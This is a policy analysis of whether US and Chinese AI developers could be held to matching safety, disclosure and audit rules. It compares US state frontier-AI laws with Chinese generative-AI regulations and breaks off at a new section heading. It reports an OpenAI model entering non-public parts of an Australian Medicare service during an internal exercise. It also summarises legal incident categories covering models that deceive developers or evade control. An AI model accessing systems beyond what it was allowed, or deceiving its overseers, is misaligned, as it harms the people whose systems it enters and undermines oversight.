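# Reciprocal AI safety audits between the United States and China: can foreign developers be held to equivalent safety, disclosure and audit standards?

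## What is being demanded, and the talks in which the demand arises

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 their governments resumed talks on AI safety after a break of about two years. A fairness argument made alongside those talks holds that if one country's companies must test their systems, report accidents and admit outside inspectors, the other country's companies should have to do so too. Either government could make this reciprocity demand, which is that the other country's AI companies meet the same safety, disclosure and audit standards as its own.

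Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The developer of a closed model keeps the model's trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers and sells access to them, so a foreign inspector can test the model only with access that the developer grants. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run, test and alter the model without permission. Even then, an inspector cannot learn from the weights how the developer trained the model or what its internal tests found. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

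An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A safety audit is an independent check of a developer's models, safeguards and safety claims against a stated standard. An auditor may run evaluations, but will also want to know whether the developer ran the tests it claims and whether it left out bad results. Disclosure is the information a developer must publish or give to a regulator, such as test results and incident reports.

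### The parts of the demand and its uses

A government could demand matching safety rules, disclosure or audits, separately or together. Safety rules govern conduct, such as which tests a company must run before it releases a model, and officials can compare two countries' rules largely by reading them. To compare disclosure, they need the documents that companies file, some of which may be confidential. Audits require an independent party to have access to the company, or at least to its systems. A rival government will probably find audits the hardest to accept, but without them, outsiders have to take the company's word that it follows the rules and reports accurately.

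A government can also use the demand in two ways. It may make meeting the standard a precondition for talks, so that American officials would decline to negotiate until Chinese companies met it, or Chinese officials would decline until American companies did. Alternatively, it may start talks and make a common standard one of the things to be negotiated. A politician who says that China must meet the same standards could mean either, and the difference matters a great deal to the side that has to act first.

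### What "equivalent" could mean

People who ask for equivalent standards may want identical rules, with the same definitions, thresholds and deadlines. They may want rules that achieve equal results, even if the wording differs. Or they may want mutual recognition, in which each country audits its own firms and the other accepts the results without repeating the audits.

Incident reporting is a useful duty to test these on. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' or clients' records. Suppose a Chinese company's model did the same thing, and American law required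 developers to report such events.

Demanding identical rules would mean asking China to adopt the same duty in the same words, with the same list of reportable incidents and the same deadline, such as 72 hours. Small differences in wording would then decide cases. If American law covered any unauthorised entry into an outside system and Chinese law covered only entry that harmed people, the Medicare case would count in one country and probably not in the other. Identical rules are attractive because lawyers can check for them on paper. But both countries can pass the same law while only one regulator enforces it, and at least one legislature would have to rewrite its law.

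Someone who wanted equal results would ask only whether the Chinese government learns of the event soon enough, and in enough detail, to act on it. A report from the company would achieve that, and a regulator with a standing power to inspect the company's logs might too. This standard allows for different legal systems, but it is much harder to measure. The obvious measure is the share of serious incidents that the regulator learns about within a set time, but nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there were.

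Under mutual recognition, the Chinese company would report to a Chinese authority such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services there. The American government would accept a Chinese audit as sufficient proof that the company's reports were complete, and Chinese officials would likewise accept American audits of OpenAI, so no company would face a foreign inspector. Auditors and regulators would bear the burden, because each government would need to be convinced that the other's were competent and independent enough to trust.

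Whether Chinese audits count as equivalent also depends on whether the word means identical rules or equal results. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, compared Chinese rules with American proposals for oversight during training. He says the main difference is who gets access and when. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no current Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. An American who insisted on identical rules would have to fault both countries, because the embedded evaluator is only a proposal in the United States and American law does not require one. If the American insisted on equal results instead, he would first have to show what a Chinese regulator's inspection misses.

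### Who has asked for it

The full demand, for matching rules, disclosure and audits before talks can begin, has no clear originator. No American or Chinese official, legislator or executive makes it in the prominent statements of autumn 2026. There are related statements, most of which followed "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published on the weekend of 12–13 September 2026.

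Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, followed by regulation, then government-backed coordination among democratic states, and ultimately global agreements with China on testing, dangerous applications and the pace of development (Carr, 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*). American companies would therefore accept outside evaluators before Chinese companies did, and a matching standard would be an eventual goal rather than a precondition. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and in the same essay he asked Washington to keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, as ABC News reported.

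He was more specific at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. At the same meeting, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for fast, shared incident reporting, which covers part of the demand for reciprocal disclosure but would apply to everyone rather than single out China.

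Legislators came closest to this demand the same week, when seventeen Democratic senators wrote to President Donald Trump before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The senators, among them Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They proposed common rules for testing advanced systems and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. The proposal for common testing rules is a demand for equivalence, probably in the sense of identical rules. The senators wanted negotiations to start at once and to produce these rules.

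Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead American negotiator, has described US aims in different ways. In May 2026 he said that the administration would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He added that he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading the race. Taken literally, this is the version of the demand in which both countries follow identical rules, with the United States writing them. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed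 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech is weak evidence that Bessent supports the reciprocity demand, because he was using "reciprocity" to describe the whole relationship, including trade, and an exchange of practices would not bind any company.

Trump has claimed that stricter American rules could let China overtake the United States, but he has not turned this into a call for Chinese companies to accept audits. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, one of his leading AI advisers, rejected any bargaining over the pace of AI development, arguing that Washington could not verify Chinese commitments. Someone who holds that view would have little use for a demand that China meet equivalent standards, whether as a condition for talks or as a result of them, because Washington could not verify the promise in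 either case.

No prominent Chinese statement from these months makes the reverse demand, that American developers meet Chinese standards. Carr argues that Western commentators treat China as a difficult country that will be the last to join a system the United States and its allies must first create, even though China already has extensive assessments, filing requirements, technical standards and government oversight. A Chinese negotiator could use that argument to ask why American companies face no comparable filing duty.

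### The objection from Beijing

Chinese officials and state media have instead focused on the motive behind American proposals. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, links the rebuke to China's wish to take part as an equal when countries set AI standards. ABC News reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

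Such outlets indicate official thinking but do not bind the government. Xi's own words are more authoritative, and milder. In July he said the world must keep AI under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". That month China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as referring to American export controls on chips.

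The suspicion has a factual basis. Washington has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and Amodei asked for both safety cooperation and continued chip restrictions in the same essay. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met. Bessent then said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

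Still, the objection does not amount to a refusal to talk about risk. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast (*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*) that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because both increasingly needed it. On Schaefer's reading, the objection is strongest against identical rules that Washington drafts and Chinese companies must adopt unchanged. It is weaker against a standard that officials from both countries write and that applies equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors.

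### The official talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting imposed any duty on companies, and the two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks for two years.

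The subject came up again in May 2026, when Trump met Xi in Beijing. In an interview that month, Bessent said the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He made his remark about rolling out American practices in the same interview.

A formal exchange followed on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were holding trade talks. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Chinese accounts were briefer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI only in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism,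 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention a notification proposal. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, noted that the two sides had agreed to keep talking despite mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

The Korea Times commentary had urged the governments to keep AI safety separate from the rest of their economic contest, so that neither could trade it away. The governments instead put it in the trade talks, alongside tariffs. Officials who want matching audits can offer something in return there, and officials who dislike the idea can ask for a concession in another field in exchange for accepting it.

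Xi's state visit to Washington came next. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Chinese government's account of the meeting added that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Trump's claim that Beijing shared his hands-off approach is hard to reconcile with that account.

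On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term the leaders chose over "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said that it would cover the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The choice of name could affect the scope of any agreement. An agreement on "super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced systems, while one on AI could include the public chatbots that Chinese regulators already supervise.

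The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks, but it falls well short of reciprocal reporting. It connects two governments and puts no duty on any developer. A government can pass on only the incidents it has heard about, so the channel depends on each country's own reporting rules. EconoTimes found that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

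In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go beyond the alert channel and cover the testing of advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology. Pre-release testing is the closest either government has come to the reciprocity demand in its statements about the talks. However, it is an American expectation, and China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it.

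Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese government said that both sides had promised greater cooperation on AI, but Washington had not yet published its account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi considered some limits on AI a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report relayed in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling a Fox News correspondent, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and also quotes his condition that the rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Two months earlier he had wanted to leave things unchanged. His new position is at least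 compatible with common standards, but nobody can hold a company to a limit that the two presidents did not define.

On 20 November Bessent announced that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement applies to armed forces, not commercial developers.

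The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The future of the tariff truce also appears to depend on that meeting, so the leaders will probably have to divide their time between AI and trade.

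## The rules that would have to match

The binding American rules on frontier models come from three states and apply to companies that train very large models. China's binding rules come from national regulators, chiefly the CAC, and apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. A company can fall under both sets of rules, one or neither, depending on how large its model is and who uses it.

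### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its heaviest duties start a year later.

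The three laws share most of their definitions. They define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) of training compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws aim at catastrophic risk. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

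- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-person threshold and an additional test based on computing costs in New York. The amended bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published contains neither and uses California's figures.

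Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. Their transparency reports must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

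None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework it wrote. Two companies can therefore comply fully even if one is far more cautious than the other. Chinese companies held to this "American standard" would have to write, publish and follow a standard of their own, but they could make it less strict than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

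The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. California's list has four entries:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

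New York and Illinois copied the list. OpenAI's Medicare incident would probably not have been reportable under it, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. Only the entry on deception could apply, and only if the model had misled OpenAI to get past the company's controls. If an American official asked Chinese companies to report incidents on the same terms as American companies, the official would probably not hear of a similar case in China.

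California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a big enough model would have to report incidents but would face no such fine if it didn't.

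### Audits, which one state requires

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Early drafts of New York's law included third-party audits, but legislators dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

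The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded final passage, requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the company first qualifies as one if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company published, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

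The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

This audit checks compliance with the law. The auditor asks whether the company followed its own framework and described it honestly, but does not have to determine whether the model is safe. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the audit as covering the Act's framework requirements. Incident reporting is in a separate section of the bill, so an auditor may not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. That gap is important for anyone who wants audits to catch omissions.

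California has begun to set up a system for auditing AI developers, but hiring an auditor is voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to hire one to develop or release a model. An audit may help a developer in a lawsuit over harm, because a judge may treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The companion bill, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns the registration of AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that the registry will include standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

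An American official who demanded audits of Chinese companies at the end of 2026 would therefore be asking for something these laws do not yet require of any American frontier developer. The demand would be easier to defend after January 2028, but it would still rest on one state's law.

### Washington's part is voluntary

No federal statute appears to impose a general safety duty on frontier developers. When Newsom signed the California bills, he said that the federal government "must step forward with robust, national regulations", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself, according to his office. Both men were promoting their own legislation, but the Trump administration's position also suggests that no such statute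 exists. The administration has opposed state laws on AI developers and promoted a comprehensive federal law to replace them, which would make little sense if one were already in force.

The federal government has obtained promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord goes further than California's or New York's law because it includes an auditor, but it is not legally binding.

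China has a looser counterpart in the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, made through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to test their models for weaknesses and to be more open about safety. Reciprocal promises would be the easiest demand to meet, because neither country would have to pass a law, but they would give a sceptical government the least assurance.

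### China's rules on public services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. They set no compute or revenue threshold, so a small company with a modest chatbot can have the same duties as Alibaba.

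The Measures require lawful sources of training data and clear rules for the people who label it. A provider that finds illegal output must promptly stop it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report it to the authorities. Regulators can also demand an account of the training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some of these duties apply to the training stage, even though a company is subject to them only because it offers a service to the public.

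A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and complete a filing. In practice this covers most public chatbots. A company with its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests its training data, its model and its safety measures, either by itself or through an outside assessor it has hired.
2. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions.
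3. Provincial officials review the papers and test the model themselves, and may ask for changes.
4. They pass the application to the CAC in Beijing for a further review.
5. If the CAC accepts the filing, the company receives a number, which it displays to users, and can launch the service.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually goes through a shorter registration. Algorithms need a separate filing that includes information on how they work.

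The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks that the assessment should look for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that ignored it would have trouble completing its filing.

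TC260-003, the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, set specific pass marks for these tests. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers to be acceptable. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a list it should answer. The American state laws contain no pass marks.

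Other Chinese laws add general duties. An article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not list tests for developers to run. The amendments also raised the top fine for the gravest cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Separate rules give ordinary network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Those deadlines are far shorter than any American one, but the rules cover attacks, outages and data leaks in general, so they would probably not apply to an AI model that deceived its developer during a test without harming a network.

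China's rules on services that imitate human personality took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered emotional dependence, self-harm and the protection of minors. The three American frontier laws have no equivalent rules.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, covers dangers that American legislators worry about, such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Zhao says it even asks developers to validate safety during training, but is only guidance. In July 2026, TC260 also released a guide to deploying AI agents securely, and in September it opened a consultation on a guide to developing them. Both are practice guides rather than mandatory standards. Some of this may become law, since the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as already planning much more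 AI regulation.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | American state laws (binding) | Chinese rules (binding) | Voluntary or advisory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever their size | White House accord: six American companies. Framework 3.0: Chinese developers generally |
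| What triggers the duty | Training, releasing or internally using a frontier model | Offering a public service; filing applies if the service could influence public opinion | Accord: a company's signature |
| What must be published | Safety framework and transparency report; in Illinois, a redacted audit report from 2028 | Filing number; labels on AI-generated content | No legal duty |
| What goes to the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use; in New York and Illinois, a statement of ownership | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and labelling rules; details of training data and algorithms on request | No legal duty |
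| Incident deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents, one hour for critical infrastructure; prompt reporting of illegal output | No legal duty |
| Independent audit | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | None; a company may assess itself | Accord: external auditor. California's SB 813: state-designated auditors for companies that want one |
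| Access during training | No right for outside evaluators | Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms; no continuing role for outside evaluators | Framework 3.0 asks developers to validate safety during training |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws | None |

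### Content and dangerous capabilities

The two systems are less alike than the table makes them look, because they use words such as "safety", "assessment" and "incident" for different things. Chinese assessors mostly test what a chatbot tells its users, while an American framework deals with what a model could do if someone misused it or people lost control of it. A model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in a power company's software might still pass every question in a Chinese test bank, and one with no dangerous abilities could fail because it discussed the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

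There is some overlap, since a refusal test can include requests for help with explosives or hacking, and Chinese regulators who inspect training data might notice material that teaches a model to make weapons. But a refusal test measures whether the model declines to help, and a clever user may get around a refusal. To measure the underlying capability, an evaluator has to try hard to make the model succeed at the dangerous task, often with its safeguards switched off. China's binding rules do not require this kind of test. The American laws do not prescribe one either, but they require a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and to summarise the results.

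The two countries' rules also differ on models that the public cannot use. American duties can begin when training begins, and a large developer must report on the risks of a model that only its own staff use. The Chinese Measures exclude a model that stays inside the company, so Chinese officials could make little use of them to learn about an accident during an internal training exercise, such as the Medicare case.

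There is a similar gap for open-weight models. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying counts as deploying it, so publishing the weights of a frontier model triggers the transparency report. In China, Zhao says, releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. If that reading is right, a Chinese developer can publish a powerful model worldwide without a filing, so long as nobody runs it as a public service in China. Trivium estimated that roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, build on Chinese ones. Closing this gap would probably do more for an American who wanted equal results than any change to Chinese content tests.

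### Would a Chinese model cross the American threshold?

The American duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, and a short calculation can show whether a Chinese model is near that line. Developers of language models often estimate training compute as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token, and in many recent models they are a small part of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

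Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the necessary figures for Kimi K2, an open-weight model it released in July 2025. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 1/34 of the American threshold. It is also below the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25, above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

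The result depends heavily on which parameter count is used. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters in total, and an official who put that number into the formula by mistake would get roughly 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. The formula also leaves out later training that the statutes count, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Even if that later training had used as much computation as the original training, Kimi K2 would be at about one-seventeenth of the threshold.

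The estimate describes a model from mid-2025, and Moonshot has released newer ones since. A model trained on the same 15.5 trillion tokens would need nearly 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach 10^26, but developers can also get there by using more data and more reinforcement learning. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models worldwide exceed the threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably be Chinese, though American limits on chip sales may keep Chinese developers below the threshold, and so outside the American rules that use it, for longer.

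The revenue test divides Chinese companies differently. Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, reported 2024 revenues of roughly $43 million and $31 million in their listing documents. Both would have been far below $500 million, though such companies can grow quickly. Alibaba earns well over $100 billion a year and easily meets the test. But its 2025 model Qwen3, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes to about 5 × 10^24 operations, some 21 times below the compute threshold. A company must meet both tests to count as a large frontier developer, so Illinois would not require an audit of Moonshot based on Kimi K2 or of Alibaba based on Qwen3.

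The American rules, applied word for word, would therefore impose no obligations on the companies behind two of China's best-known models of 2025. Politicians who say that Chinese companies should meet American standards probably do not intend this. They could propose a lower threshold, which would also cover more American companies, or one based on a model's capabilities. A capability threshold would suit the purpose better, because efficient training and copying from stronger models can make a small model dangerous, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rules apply to it. SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders currently cannot verify this with any confidence for a closed foreign model whose developer publishes neither its active parameters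 nor its token count.

### What a Chinese company would have to add

Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible in the three states, wherever it is based. That would include Alibaba if it trained a model above the threshold and offered it to users there, though a state might not be able to enforce the laws against a company in Hangzhou.

Alibaba's staff would find some of the work familiar, because they already prepare security assessments for the CAC and have instructions in Framework 3.0 to consider models that escape or deceive. They would have to turn this into a public framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish summaries of the results, and report to the states on internal use. From 2028 they would also need an independent auditor. A Chinese filing could supply some of the evidence on training data and refusals, but hardly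 any on whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Other duties assume that the developer is American. A company may redact parts of a published document to protect American national security, public safety, its own cybersecurity or its trade secrets, or to comply with federal or state law. None of these grounds lets a Chinese company withhold information because Chinese law makes it a state secret. California and Illinois also forbid a frontier developer to stop its risk staff from reporting serious dangers to a federal authority, so Alibaba would have to let employees in Hangzhou report them to the American government. New York and Illinois require a privately held company to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or who did so in the previous five years.

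A fair version of the demand would replace these provisions with Chinese counterparts. The employee could report to a Chinese authority, and the company could redact information to protect Chinese national security on the same terms that American companies can for American security. Both changes would reduce what Washington could learn about Chinese models, so it would have to decide whether it wanted a matching rule or more information.

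The state laws already contain an equal-results test for equivalence. A developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule if state officials have designated that rule as "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act this way, provided that the federal rule also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. Only federal laws, regulations and guidance qualify, so a Chinese rule would not count even if it were stricter in every respect. Mutual recognition would therefore need new legislation in each state or a federal law that overrode the state laws.

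SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements", and does not limit this to American ones. But no developer needs such an audit in California, so a Chinese company would gain little from having one accepted.

### What an American company would have to add

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots to the public in mainland China, so the Interim Measures currently impose no requirements on them. If OpenAI wanted to launch ChatGPT in Shanghai, it would have to assess its training data and its answers against the 31 risks, build the question banks and keyword lists, label AI-generated content, complete the filing and wait for a result. It would also have to explain its training data and algorithms to regulators when asked, which no American state requires in the same form. OpenAI's published safety framework and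 its tests for biological or cyber risks would help very little with the Chinese questions on political content.

The largest change for American developers may be the wait for approval. In the United States, a company can publish its transparency report when it releases a model, and no state official has to approve the release. In China, officials review a service before its release and can hold it back. For an American developer under pressure to release before its competitors, that wait would matter more than the paperwork.

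Beijing could instead demand that Washington impose comparable duties at home. The First Amendment would almost certainly prevent the US government from requiring chatbots to uphold an official set of political values, but copying the procedural parts of the Chinese rules is more realistic. Congress could require companies to file a safety assessment before they release a frontier model, and authorize officials to test the model themselves and inspect its training data. These rules could fairly be called equivalent to the Chinese procedure, with tests for dangerous capabilities replacing its political questions. They would also be much stricter than anything in the three state laws, and Trump, who wants only "moderate regulations", would have to persuade Congress to pass them.

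## What developers disclose and what outside tests have found

When a leading American developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a safety report, called a system card or model card, that describes its tests and safeguards. Chinese developers do this much less often, but many publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run their own tests. As a result, most public knowledge about the safety of American models comes from their developers, while much of it about Chinese models comes from foreign testers, including the US government.

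### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

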